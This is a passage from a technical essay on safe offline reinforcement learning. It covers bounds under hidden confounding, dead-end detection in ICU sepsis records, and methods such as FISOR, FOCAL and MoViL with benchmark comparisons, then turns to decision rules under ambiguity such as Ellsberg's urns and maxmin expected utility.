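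The width of this interval is the share of days on which the drivers did not take the shortcut. A longer log gives a more precise estimate of that share but does not make it smaller. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) shows that when the behaviour policy never takes a given action, the estimated bounds likewise converge to a fixed interval, not a single point, as the data grow. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity partially identified when the observed distribution is compatible with several values of it. It also reports that the statistician Cochran considered worst-case bounds for missing survey data in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too wide.

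Under a hard constraint, Manski's bounds on an action's probability of failure rarely settle whether the action is safe. They show that it is safe only if the upper bound is zero, which requires operators to have taken the action every time without a failure, and that it is unsafe only if the lower bound is above zero, which requires at least one logged failure. If operators sometimes decline an action that has never failed, the bounds can't settle whether it is safe, however long the log becomes.

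Recording the weather would help more than recording more days. The log would then show that operators took the shortcut only on dry days, without any failures. A method could allow the shortcut in dry weather, and anyone could see that the log had no records of it in wet weather.

### Limiting the hidden influence

Narrower bounds require assumptions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the bounds. A natural assumption here is that the drivers chose competently, so the shortcut would have failed at least as often on the days they avoided it as on the days they took it. This can raise the lower bound on the failure rate but can't reduce the upper bound, which is the one a judgment of safety depends on.

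Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit how strongly hidden information can have influenced the choice of action. The limit applies to the odds that the drivers choose the shortcut given everything they know, divided by the odds given only what the log records. They assume that this ratio always lies between 1/Γ and Γ. If Γ is 1, hidden information had no influence.

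In the example, no finite Γ is large enough, because the drivers always take the shortcut on dry days and never on wet ones. Assuming a finite Γ anyway wrongly implies that they sometimes took the shortcut in every kind of weather, so a long enough log would include failures from any weather that causes them. Since the log has none, the upper bound is zero for every finite Γ, and the shortcut looks perfectly safe.

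The approach works better when operators are less consistent. Suppose the drivers take the shortcut on 90% of dry days and 10% of wet ones. They still use it on half of all days, but now 4% of their shortcut trips fail. The true risk of always taking it remains 20%. Their odds of taking it are 9 on dry days and 1/9 on wet days, compared with 1 overall, so the correct limit is Γ = 9. Applying Kallus and Zhou's limit to this single decision gives the following bounds.

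| Limit Γ | Lowest possible risk | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden influence) | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 8% |
| 9 (correct) | 2.2% | 20% |
| No limit (Manski) | 2% | 52% |

The upper bound is high when each logged failure could represent many days on which the drivers stayed away. With Γ = 3, one logged trip can represent at most four days. Failed trips occur on 2% of all days, so the upper bound on the risk is 8%, and the bounds exclude the true value.

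No one can tell from the log which Γ is correct. Namkoong and colleagues recommend choosing it with experts, such as the doctors who made the decisions, and finding the Γ at which the conclusion would change. Their Γ compares the odds under one hidden condition with the odds under another, so it would be 81 for the same drivers. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use a limit like Kallus and Zhou's to choose policies by worst-case results.

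When hidden information influences many decisions in a row, even a small influence can have a large effect. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which a hidden coin flip determines the outcome and the actions have no effect. The operator slightly favours action 1 when the outcome will be good, and with Γ = 2 by their definition, chooses it 59% of the time in good cases and 41% of the time in bad ones. Among runs in which the operator chose action 1 ten times in a row, good outcomes outnumber bad ones by 32 to 1. A standard method would therefore estimate that always choosing action 1 succeeds 97% of the time, when the true figure is 50%, and even unlimited data would not correct the error.

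Useful bounds for sequences of decisions therefore require further assumptions. Kallus and Zhou assume that past actions do not influence the hidden factor. Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden information affects only one decision. They tested their bounds in a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which hidden information influenced only the initial choice about antibiotics. With a true Γ of 5, their bounds showed that giving antibiotics immediately was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A simpler bound supported that conclusion only up to 1.75. Neither assumption fits a patient whose unrecorded condition changes with treatment and influences every later decision.

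### Dead ends in intensive care

Intensive-care records have both hidden information and interrupted episodes, because staff sometimes stop treatment when they expect a patient to die. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) searched such records for doomed states, which they call medical dead-ends. Their data came from 19,611 sepsis patients, of whom 1,881 died. For every four-hour period, the records gave 44 measurements and showed which of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) the patient received.

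Fatemi and colleagues trained one network to estimate the lowest achievable probability of death after each treatment and another to estimate the highest achievable probability of recovery. They prove that a state is a dead-end exactly when the true lowest probability of death is 1 for every treatment. In practice, they raised a red flag by comparing the median estimate over the 25 treatments with much weaker thresholds, 25% for death and 75% for recovery. Using the median reduces the danger that an overly optimistic estimate for one treatment makes a dead-end seem safe. But the median crosses the threshold once 13 treatments look bad, even though a dead-end requires all 25 to fail.

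The flags did identify patients at high risk. In the test group of 2,942 patients, 32.6% of those who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of those who survived. Since there were far more survivors, these percentages amount to about 92 patients who died and 13 who survived. About one in eight patients flagged for that long therefore survived, which proves that these survivors were not in a dead-end.

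The records cannot show whether another treatment would have saved a patient who died. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), which introduces a simulated benchmark for sepsis treatment, notes that after a death it is generally impossible to determine which changes in care would have led to survival. Fatemi and colleagues report that treatments with better estimated values were available for the patients who died, but those estimates come from the same log. They also did not test their method on another hospital's data or ask clinicians to review the treatments it advised against, and they expected some extrapolation errors to remain.

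Fatemi and colleagues define death as the last recorded point for a patient who died, which can be hours or days before biological death. These deaths include cases in which staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. In such cases the log shows little treatment followed by death, and doesn't show what continued treatment would have achieved. A state can therefore look hopeless partly because the staff believed it was, and may be wrongly judged unsafe. Clinicians' notes about "comfort measures only", which Fatemi and colleagues treat as confirmation that dead-ends exist, show that the staff had lost hope but not that every treatment would have failed.

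Hidden differences in how ill patients are can also make useful treatments look harmful. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues found in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment because the relationship between treatment and mortality was confounded.

Later work has refined the methods without removing these obstacles. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) estimates the risk of a dead-end from a distribution of possible values, using data from 6,188 sepsis patients in a newer version of the same database. Another problem is that robust patients may survive poor treatment while very ill ones die despite good treatment, so *medR* (2026) rewards short-term improvements in the patient's condition and uses survival only to check the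 result. However, *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026), which trained policies on 47,144 intensive-care stays, warns that policies may put patients at risk to achieve modest short-term gains.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) examines what happens when a system learns from records in which doctors withdrew treatment. The records do not indicate when a patient moved to comfort care, so a reduction in drugs looks the same whether the patient was recovering or dying. Ren and Liao compared two models. One imitates clinicians and takes the clinicians' earlier treatments as an input, while the other, which is their own, does not use those treatments as an input. They then changed only the patients' recorded lactate, a blood marker that rises in shock.

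Guidelines call for more treatment as lactate rises. Ren and Liao's model increased treatment by about 10% over the range they tested, but the imitating model cut it by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels. The imitating model's behaviour was more dangerous, yet it did better on both standard measures. It fit the log more closely, with a prediction error of 0.0098 compared with 0.0742 for Ren and Liao's model, and its estimated policy value was slightly higher.

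Ren and Liao attribute this to withdrawn care, which is plausible, but they had no comfort-care labels and so could not test it directly. Their model differs from the other in several ways, so the comparison does not show which change helped. The lactate result comes from one training run per model, and the patients came from a single medical centre in Boston.

Like PROCO's description of the hazard, the guidelines add knowledge that the log lacks, and they too can be incomplete. Ren and Liao therefore use the test only to reject policies, and say that any that pass still need trials with new patients.

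## Does relying only on logged actions cure the optimism?

The most common remedy for overrated actions is to search for a safe action only among those in the log. In the corridor with the icy slope, nobody had tried going back from cell 4, and a method that estimated the result wrongly found a way out. With only logged actions allowed, the one option in that cell is "forward", which leads to the pit, so the method correctly judges the cell unsafe. This restriction treats every untried action as a failure, which is a simple case of the worst-case reasoning in robust Markov decision processes.

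Relying only on logged actions causes some safe states to be judged unsafe, because the log lacks the action that would have worked. It also doesn't correct optimism that comes from lucky records, chance outcomes or states that the log never reached.

### FISOR's softened minimum

With a handful of states and actions, a program can list what the log contains for each state. In a continuous task, almost no state occurs twice, so a method has to pool records from similar states. FISOR, the method that Zheng and colleagues built around the discounted update, does this with expectile regression. Alongside Q(s,a), it trains a second network, V(s), to minimise the average over the log of

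w × (Q(s,a) − V(s))², where w = 1 − τ if Q(s,a) is above V(s), and w = τ if it is below.

With τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average of Q over the logged actions. With τ = 0.9, actions with Q below V count nine times as much as those with Q above it, which pulls V towards the Q of the safest actions. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the lowest Q among the logged actions. FISOR's update uses V(s') instead of the minimum over a', so this part of the training never uses a value for an unlogged action.

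FISOR uses τ = 0.9, so V can still be well above the true minimum. Suppose five equally common logged actions have values of −1, 2, 4, 6 and 9. The first is safe, so the state is feasible. With τ = 0.9, V is 0.92, which is below the average of 4 but still positive, so FISOR rejects the state. With τ = 0.99, V would be −0.76, and FISOR would accept it.

How many of the logged actions must be safe before FISOR accepts a state? With its labels of −1 and 25 and γ = 0.99, an action that causes immediate failure has a value of 24.74. If the other logged actions lead to permanent safety, with a value of −1, V is zero or below only if

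τ × (share of safe actions) ≥ 24.74 × (1 − τ) × (share of unsafe actions).

The middle column of the table gives the smallest share that satisfies this condition. The last column covers a state where the safe action leads back to the same state, so the system faces the same choice at every step.

| τ | Share needed for one choice | Share needed if the choice recurs for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.1% | 99.96% |
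| 0.9 (FISOR) | 73.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.99 | 20.0% | 96.2% |
| 0.999 | 2.4% | 71.2% |

All of these states are feasible, because the safe action always works, but FISOR rejects many of them. The problem gets worse with more choices ahead, because each step adds a little of the bad actions' danger to the value of the good one. If 10% of the logged actions at every step cause a crash, FISOR accepts a state with three such choices ahead but rejects one with four.

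Zheng and colleagues saw the same tendency in a navigation task with two hazards, where lowering τ shrank the estimated safe set. They considered this acceptable, since a smaller set favours safe policies.

However, a softened minimum does not protect against luck. In the earlier example of ten actions that each fail 5% of the time, with 20 records of each, an exact minimum over the average values accepts the state in 98.8% of logs. A softened minimum with τ = 0.9 still accepts it in about 95%.

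Pooling similar states can also bring back the optimism about untried actions. The braking car needs 38.6 metres to stop from 100 km/h. Suppose the log shows a driver braking successfully from 39 metres, but nobody braking from 38. A network that treats the two distances as nearly the same will wrongly predict that the car can also stop from 38 metres.

FISOR also goes beyond the logged actions when it acts. Its policy is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into actions resembling the logged ones. At each step, the policy generates 16 actions and the system carries out the one with the lowest estimated danger. This again takes a minimum over uncertain estimates, although over a narrower range of actions.

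In states that FISOR classifies as infeasible, it is trained only to limit violations, not to gain reward. When Zheng and colleagues removed this part of the training, the average safety cost on six tasks with a simulated car rose from 0.53 to 4.09 times the permitted amount. The cars must therefore have spent time in states that FISOR had classified as infeasible. A violation was probably still avoidable in some of those states, though good actions can also shorten an unavoidable one.

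### Giving unlogged actions a high cost

Constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ), a 2022 method, treats unlogged actions as unsafe and learns about rewards only from actions it estimates to be safe. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested it on DSRL, their collection of logs from 38 simulated tasks. In the nine driving tasks, CPQ caused very few violations but earned less reward than any recorded run. Its scores were between −0.04 and −0.08, on a scale where 0 is the lowest reward recorded for the task and 1 is the highest.

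But CPQ was not reliably cautious. In two tasks in which a simulated car has to press buttons, its costs were 9.7 and 12.5 times the limit. Liu and colleagues blame inaccurate cost estimates, which can lead a method to take too many risks when they are too low and to be overcautious when they are too high. Zheng and colleagues add that assigning high costs to unlogged actions distorts the learned values. A network generalises between similar actions, so raising the estimated cost of an unlogged action tends to raise the estimates for similar logged actions. That could explain the poor driving rewards. Raising those estimates would not correct an underestimate for some other action, and such an underestimate may explain the high costs in the button tasks.

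*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) scores each logged action by the worst cost that follows it in the record, multiplied by 0.95 for every step of delay. The method then generates new state-action pairs and raises the estimated cost of those that look unsafe or unlike the log. An action counts as unsafe if its score exceeds 0.5, so with a violation cost of 1, the violation must occur within 13 steps. An action that makes a crash unavoidable 20 steps later therefore gets a safe label. The score can also overstate the danger of an action, because it depends on what the operator did next. If a driver could have braked but did not, the crash still raises the scores of the earlier actions.

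### FOCAL keeps FISOR's judgments

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* introduced a method called FOCAL in November 2026. FOCAL estimates feasibility in the same way as FISOR, with the same labels, discount factor and τ, so the shares in the table above apply to it too. It differs in how it turns the estimates into a policy.

FISOR imitates logged actions, weighting each one exponentially by how good it is estimated to be. In states it classifies as feasible, overestimating an action's reward advantage by 1 multiplies that action's weight by e³, or about 20, unless the weight reaches a cap. A few errors can therefore dominate the policy. FOCAL instead shifts its actions slightly towards higher estimated reward in states it classifies as feasible and towards lower estimated danger elsewhere, while a second term keeps them close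 to the logged ones. Estimation errors then have a proportional effect instead of an exponential one.

FOCAL also varies its proposed actions less when the estimated danger is close to zero. It generates 16 actions and carries out the one with the highest estimated reward among those it classifies as feasible. It takes 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps of a simulated walking robot, while FISOR takes about 18.

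None of this makes the feasibility estimates more accurate. The FOCAL paper checked them against what happened after each action during test runs. In three tasks, FOCAL had judged the action feasible at between 12.5% and 25.7% of the steps that preceded or involved a violation, and infeasible at between 22% and 32% of the steps with no later violation. In the task with a four-legged robot running in a circle, about one in ten actions judged feasible came before a violation in the same run.

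These figures include more than errors about feasibility, because the check also counts a favourable verdict as wrong when a safe way forward existed but FOCAL later made a mistake. Still, they show that a favourable verdict was often a poor predictor of what happened next.

### MoViL's yes-or-no labels

Wang and Zhang carry out the removal procedure from the first section directly on logged records. Their method, MoViL (monotone viability learning), replaces numerical danger values with yes-or-no labels:

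1. The starting set contains every state that satisfies the constraint.
2. In each round, a logged step gets a "yes" if it caused no violation and its next state was still in the set after the previous round. Otherwise it gets a "no".
3. A network learns to predict the label from the state alone. Its prediction estimates how often the operators' actions in that state led back into the set.
4. A state stays in the set if this share is at least p_min, which is 10% in the main experiments.
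5. A state also stays through round k if the log shows at least k steps in a row from it without a violation, whatever the network predicts. Wang and Zhang call this witness protection.
6. The rounds end once the share of held-out states that pass has almost stopped falling, or after a maximum number of rounds.

This method also uses expectile weighting, with τ = 0.995. The weighting exaggerates small shares of working actions, so a state in which 10% of the logged actions work gets a raw prediction of about 96%. As τ approaches 1, the prediction approaches 100% for any positive share and so becomes a test of whether at least one logged action works. A calibration step reverses the exaggeration so that the 10% threshold applies to the actual share.

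The yes-or-no labels prevent the build-up of danger that affects FISOR. If 10% of the logged actions at every step cause a crash, the share that works stays at 90% in every round, so the state passes however many such choices lie ahead.

Witness protection guards against mistakes that the removal procedure cannot undo. Suppose only 5% of the actions logged in cell 3 of the corridor are "back". The network would remove this safe cell, but a recorded run that goes from cell 3 to cell 1 and stays there for another 50 steps protects cell 3 for 52 rounds. When Wang and Zhang switched this protection off, rewards fell. Violations rose even though the change removes states from the set, probably because MoViL then rejects more of its usual actions and has to rely on its fallback.

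After the rounds, two more networks learn to predict whether an action leads back into the set. MoViL's usual policy imitates high-reward runs with few violations, and the action it proposes passes if both networks score it at least 0.99. If it fails, MoViL falls back on the action with the lowest predicted cost among ten candidates. This fallback matters because MoViL does not check the chosen action, and takes it even if none of the ten would pass.

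### When the estimate has a guarantee

Wang and Zhang prove that, under certain conditions, the estimated set lies between a well-supported part of the safe set and the true set for each round. Let C be a group of states in which at least a share α of the operators' actions avoid a violation and lead back into C. Suppose that the network never overestimates the share of "yes" labels by more than ε₊ or underestimates it by more than ε₋. If transitions are deterministic and

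ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋,

then MoViL keeps every state in C and no state from which failure within k steps is unavoidable.

The proof goes round by round. If no action from a state leads back into the set, the true share is zero, so the network's estimate is at most ε₊. This is below the threshold, so MoViL removes the state. If a state belongs to C, the true share is at least α, so the estimate is at least α − ε₋, which is high enough for MoViL to keep the state.

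With p_min = 10%, any overestimate of the share by the network must be below ten percentage points in every state still in the set, including states without any records. Held-out records can reveal errors only where the log has data. If the log contains no actions from cell 4, a network that has learned that most actions work in cells 1 to 3 may predict a share close to 100% for cell 4 as well. The true share there is zero, so the error would be about 100 points.

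The last state of an interrupted run has this problem, because the log records no action from it. In the barrier test from the previous section, the engineers always stepped in before a collision, so every logged step gets a "yes" in the first round. The network then has only "yes" examples to learn from, so every state stays in the set and later rounds give the same result.

The condition on α can also make MoViL reject safe states. Suppose braking hard was the only action that would have worked in a dangerous situation, but only 2% of the drivers did it. If p_min is above 2%, MoViL rejects the state unless a recorded run protects it. Lowering p_min to 1% would keep the state, but then the network's overestimates would have to stay below one percentage point. In one task with a simulated drone, raising p_min from 0.5% to 20% reduced both violations and reward, and raising it to 30% increased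 violations again.

The deterministic assumption matters because the network averages over actions and outcomes together. A share of 15% could mean either that 15% of the actions always work, in which case the state is feasible, or that every action works 15% of the time. Step 4 of MoViL treats both cases the same. If each action has an 85% chance of crashing and otherwise leads back to the same state, the state passes the 10% threshold in every round, although the chance of surviving ten steps is less than one in a million.

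The two final networks take the action as an input, so they would reject every action in this state. But the state is still in the set, so an action that reliably leads into it from a safer state would score close to 1, and MoViL would approve it. The networks would reject actions only once the system was already in the dangerous state. Even a correct score of 0.99 allows a 1% chance of failure at each step, which compounds to 87% over 200 steps.

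Stopping too early can also cause false safe verdicts, as it does in the exact removal procedure. In their test with a simulated car, Wang and Zhang stop after five consecutive checks in which the share of held-out states that pass has fallen by no more than 0.5 percentage points over eight rounds. If a long dead end contains few of the held-out states, the share may fall more slowly than that, and the procedure could stop before it reaches the dead end's entrance.

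### A test with a known answer

Wang and Zhang compared MoViL and FISOR on a Dubins car, a standard model of a vehicle that can steer but not change speed. The car moved at a speed of 1, chose a new steering angle every 0.1 time units, and had to avoid a circular obstacle with a radius of 0.8. Both methods learned from the same 200,000 logged steps. Many of these steps began near the obstacle, and the steering was either random or as hard as possible.

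The model is simple enough for the researchers to compute the safe set numerically on a fine grid. They used this set as a reference for 60,000 test states and trained each method three times. They also tested an approach that uses the sign-preserving discount of El-Hajj and colleagues and is given the car's dynamics.

| Method | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe | Training time |
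|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| El-Hajj and colleagues (known dynamics) | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 seconds |

FISOR judged some safe states unsafe, but no unsafe states safe. Its discount does not explain these errors, because discounting can only make states look safer than they are. Wang and Zhang are right that zero is not the exact boundary of the safe set for a discounted value, but this mismatch would cause unsafe states to be judged safe.

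A more likely explanation is that discounting has little effect in this task, while the softened minimum has a large one. A car heading straight for the obstacle can still avoid it by starting a full turn at least 0.70 units from the edge. Any closer and it crashes within about ten steps, but FISOR's discount hides only failures more than 324 steps away. MoViL's accuracy levelled off after about ten rounds, which is consistent with this explanation.

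Near the edge of the safe set, the car can escape only by turning hard in the right direction for several steps. Many of the logged actions there fail, and they raise FISOR's estimate of the danger at each of those steps. FISOR also trains two Q networks and uses the higher estimate, which raises the estimated danger further. The experiment did not isolate these causes, but repeating it with τ closer to 1 would test the explanation.

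The test was favourable to MoViL. The dynamics were deterministic, the log recorded the full state, and 200,000 steps covered a state space of only three dimensions. The log also contained many hard turns, so the actions that save the car were common. MoViL still judged 0.42% of the unsafe states to be safe. The theorem allows almost no such errors after 20 rounds in this task, so its conditions probably did not hold exactly even here. Because the log covered the task so well, the result is only weak evidence about how MoViL would perform on logs with gaps.

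### Results on the DSRL benchmark

Liu and colleagues produced the DSRL logs by training many policies under different safety limits and keeping a varied selection of their runs. The logs therefore contain both cautious and reckless behaviour, including many violations, which makes them much more informative about danger than logs from careful operators.

The benchmark counts a policy as safe if its average cost per run stays within a limit. Researchers have used different limits, which makes their published scores hard to compare. The table converts the scores into average cost per run for eight simulated robot tasks (Bullet-Safety-Gym) and nine driving tasks (MetaDrive). The limit was 10 in the tests by Wang and Zhang and 5 in the others.

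| Method and source of the result | Robots: reward | Robots: cost per run | Driving: reward | Driving: cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.32 | 26.4 | −0.06 | 1.2 |
| FISOR (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| FISOR (Wang and Zhang) | 0.43 | 1.7 | 0.40 | 3.8 |
| FOCAL (its developers) | 0.54 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| MoViL (Wang and Zhang) | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.3 |

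MoViL has the best average on all four measures. But the costs in the two sets of FISOR results differ by a factor of about three, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. A hard constraint would require zero cost, and MoViL's cost rounds to zero in only five of the 17 tasks.

Some of MoViL's success comes from its starting policy, which imitates the highest-reward fifth of the runs with a cost of at most 10. Wang and Zhang tested this policy without any checks on the eight robot tasks. It earned more reward than the full method, but its cost came close to the limit. A policy that always chose the action with the lowest predicted cost also had more violations than the full method, and it earned much less reward. The feasibility estimates therefore improve safety on these logs.

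### Thinning a log and removing part of it

All three methods also worked with less data. Wang and Zhang trained MoViL's safety networks on 25% of the data in three tasks, and its reward and cost barely changed. The imitation policy and the fallback's cost estimates still came from the full log. Zheng and colleagues trained all of FISOR on a tenth of the data, and it stayed within the safety limit, while the competing methods they tested did not.

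The FOCAL experiments similarly tested FOCAL and FISOR on four tasks. Using 25% of the runs, both stayed within the cost limit, but safety sometimes got worse. FISOR's cost rose from 3% of the limit to 67% in one task, and FOCAL's rose from zero to 53% in another.

Keeping a random quarter of a log does not change what it covers. If 40 runs include hard braking, about ten of them will remain, and the chance that all 40 are dropped is about one in 100,000. Estimates of failure rates become about twice as uncertain, but hard braking still makes up about the same share of the log, so the concentrability coefficient from the first section hardly changes.

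Deleting every run with hard braking is very different from random thinning, even if it removes less than 1% of the data. The coefficient becomes infinite for any policy that brakes hard, and no amount of ordinary driving data will make it finite. A method that uses only logged actions will then reject states from which hard braking would have saved the car. If the deleted runs were the only ones that showed a particular danger, the method may accept states that lead to it. Random thinning can have the same effect when events are rare. If only five runs include hard braking, a random quarter of the log will contain none of them 24% of the time.

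Besides thinning the log, Liu and colleagues tested selective deletion, and found that the effect depended on which runs were removed. When they removed the high-reward runs from the low-cost half of the range, risky behaviour looked more rewarding in the remaining log, and costs in the robot tasks usually rose. When they removed the high-reward runs from the high-cost half, costs tended to fall. But they selected runs by total reward and cost, so the runs they kept may still have contained similar states and actions.

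*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* comes closer to the situation with careful operators by training FOCAL on only the 20% of runs with the lowest cost in three tasks. The policies had no violations, but the reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 in one task and from 0.83 to 0.27 in another. The training runs still had an average cost of between 10 and 19, so the log contained examples of violations. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, where the log contained no violations, FISOR did not meet the safety limit in any task.

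## How should one decide when the log fits several models?

FISOR and MoViL each act on a single estimate of the danger in a state. But if a log contains 20 clean records of an action, the action's failure rate could be zero, or it could be 10%, since an action with that failure rate would still produce 20 clean records 12% of the time. Similarly, a log with no attempts to go back on the ice fits a corridor where going back there works just as well as it fits one where it doesn't. The models that a log does not rule out form an ambiguity set. Economists have developed several rules for choosing an action when the models in this set make different predictions.

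### Known and unknown odds

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two urns with 100 balls each. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people preferred to draw from the first urn when red won $100, and also when black did. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both choices. The first choice implies that red has a chance below 50% in that urn and the second implies the same for black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

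In a second example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets adds the same prize for yellow to both options, so the preference should not reverse. The reversal violates the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms in Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. Savage was among those who kept these choices after thinking about the conflict.

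Ellsberg called the missing factor "ambiguity". It depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information, and on whether sources agree. Seeing a sample of two or four balls hardly changed people's choices. Even a large sample may not help if it is the wrong kind of evidence. The drivers who took the shortcut only on dry days produced thousands of clean records, but none from wet days.

### Judging each option by its worst model

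Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the urn choices with a set of probabilities C instead of a single one. The value of an option f is

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where u measures how good each outcome is and E_P is the average under probability P. The person works out the expected value of each option under every member of the set, keeps the lowest figure for each, and picks the option whose lowest figure is highest. For the unknown urn, C might contain every proportion from no red balls to 100. A bet on red then has a worst-case chance of winning of zero, compared with 50% for the known urn, and so does a bet on black.

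Two axioms distinguish this rule from ordinary expected utility. The first, certainty independence, requires that someone who prefers option A to option B still prefer A when a coin flip decides whether they get the option they chose or a fixed payment that is the same either way. The classical independence axiom requires this even if another uncertain option replaces the fixed payment, but mixing uncertain options can act as a hedge. For example, someone who flips a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black in the unknown urn has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. The second axiom, uncertainty aversion, allows for hedging by requiring that a random mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either.

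Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone who satisfies these two axioms, along with some standard ones, chooses as if they were applying the maxmin formula to some set C. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, only one set C fits their choices. The theorem does not determine which set someone with a particular log ought to have. Gilboa and Schmeidler also mention that C can be read as the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, in which case their axioms support the minimax criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950. This reading is closer to the situation here, where C contains whatever the log has not ruled out.

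### One decision under several rules

For the action with 20 clean records, suppose continuing is worth 10 if it is safe and −100 if it fails, while stopping is always worth 0. If the failure rate is p, continuing is worth 10 − 110p on average, so it is better than stopping only if p is below 1/11, or 9.1%. The 95% upper bound from the first section limits p to between 0 and 13.9%.

| Rule | Failure rate used | Value of continuing | Choice | Clean records needed to continue |
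|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | 0% | 10 | continue | 1 |
| Bayesian average, uniform prior | 4.5% | 5 | continue | 10 |
| Maxmin | 13.9% | −5.3 | stop | 32 |

A rule called α-maxmin lies between these extremes, giving weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. Continuing is then worth −5.3α + 10(1 − α), which is zero at α ≈ 0.65 and negative above that, so anyone who uses a larger α should stop.

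Ellsberg proposed a similar compromise, but with the best estimate in place of the best case. He weighted the best estimate by a person's confidence in it and gave the remaining weight to the worst case. With the Bayesian value of 5 as the best estimate, continuing is worthwhile only if that confidence is above about 51%. He argued against using only the worst case, because that would ignore evidence about which probabilities are more likely.

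Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, point out that the set in maxmin mixes two things. A larger set might mean that someone has less information, or that they dislike ambiguity more. Their model separates the two:

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

Here π is one of the models and μ is a probability distribution over them. The calculation takes the expected value under each model, applies the function φ to it, and averages the results using μ. If φ is a straight line, this reduces to ordinary Bayesian averaging. If φ is concave (curves downwards), low expected values count for more than they would under that averaging.

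Suppose someone considers failure rates of 0% and 13.9% equally likely, and uses φ(x) = −e^(−ax)/a, one of the forms that Klibanoff and colleagues discuss. A larger a means a stronger dislike of ambiguity. The table gives the sure payment they would value as much as continuing.

| a | Value of continuing |
|---|---|
| close to 0 (plain average) | 2.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | −2.1 |
| 1 | −4.6 |
| infinite (maxmin) | −5.3 |

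The choice changes from continuing to stopping at a ≈ 0.086. Unlike maxmin, the smooth model doesn't depend only on the worst case, but someone has to supply the weights μ, and the answer can depend heavily on them when there is little data. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, provide axioms for the smooth model and study the special case in which the decision maker believes that the true probabilities can be learned from data. A fixed log doesn't contain the data needed to learn them for actions that nobody tried.

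### A different safe action in every model

Suppose a robot that cannot stop must turn left or right, and two models fit the log. In model A only left is safe, and in model B only right is safe. The payoffs are 10 and −100 as before.

| Choice | Model A | Model B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| Right | −100 | 10 | −100 |
| Coin flip | −45 | −45 | −45 |
| Best action for each model | 10 | 10 | 10 |

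Someone who checks each model separately will find that each contains a safe action. But no action is safe in both models, and the robot has to choose an action without knowing which model is true. It can't do what the last row describes.

The difference lies in the order of two phrases. "For every model there is a safe action" is a weaker claim than "there is an action that is safe in every model". In terms of the feasibility value, where positive means unsafe, the two calculations are

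max over models of (min over actions of Q) ≤ min over actions of (max over models of Q).

The left side can never be larger than the right side, because it uses the best action for each model separately. A method that calculates the left side can therefore be too optimistic about what the robot can do, even if it considers the worst model.

This mistake is easy to make with an ensemble of models trained on the same log. If one computes a safe set for each model and keeps only the states that are in all of them, a remaining state may still have a different safe action in each model and no action that is safe in all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five models and ten actions, and that each action has an independent 30% chance of being safe in each model. Then 87% of states have at least one safe action in every model, but only 2.4% have an action that is safe in all five.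 Real models trained on one log would agree more often, which would narrow the gap.

The coin flip improves the worst-case average from −100 to −45, as the uncertainty aversion axiom suggests. But the robot still crashes half the time in either model, so it is not safe. Under a hard constraint, randomising between two actions cannot help unless both are safe.

Checking each model separately for a safe policy is appropriate if the robot will find out which model is true before it has to commit. If a visible barrier blocks one of the two roads, the policy "look, then take the open road" is safe in both models. The robot needs one policy that works in all the models, but that policy may react to what the robot observes on the way. A later section covers dynamic consistency and rectangularity, which concern whether the worst case can change from one step to the next.

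### Which models should the log eliminate?

Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, describes the two most common rules for updating a set of models on data as opposite extremes. Full Bayesian updating applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set. Maximum-likelihood updating, from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), applies it only to the priors that gave the observed data the highest probability and discards the others.

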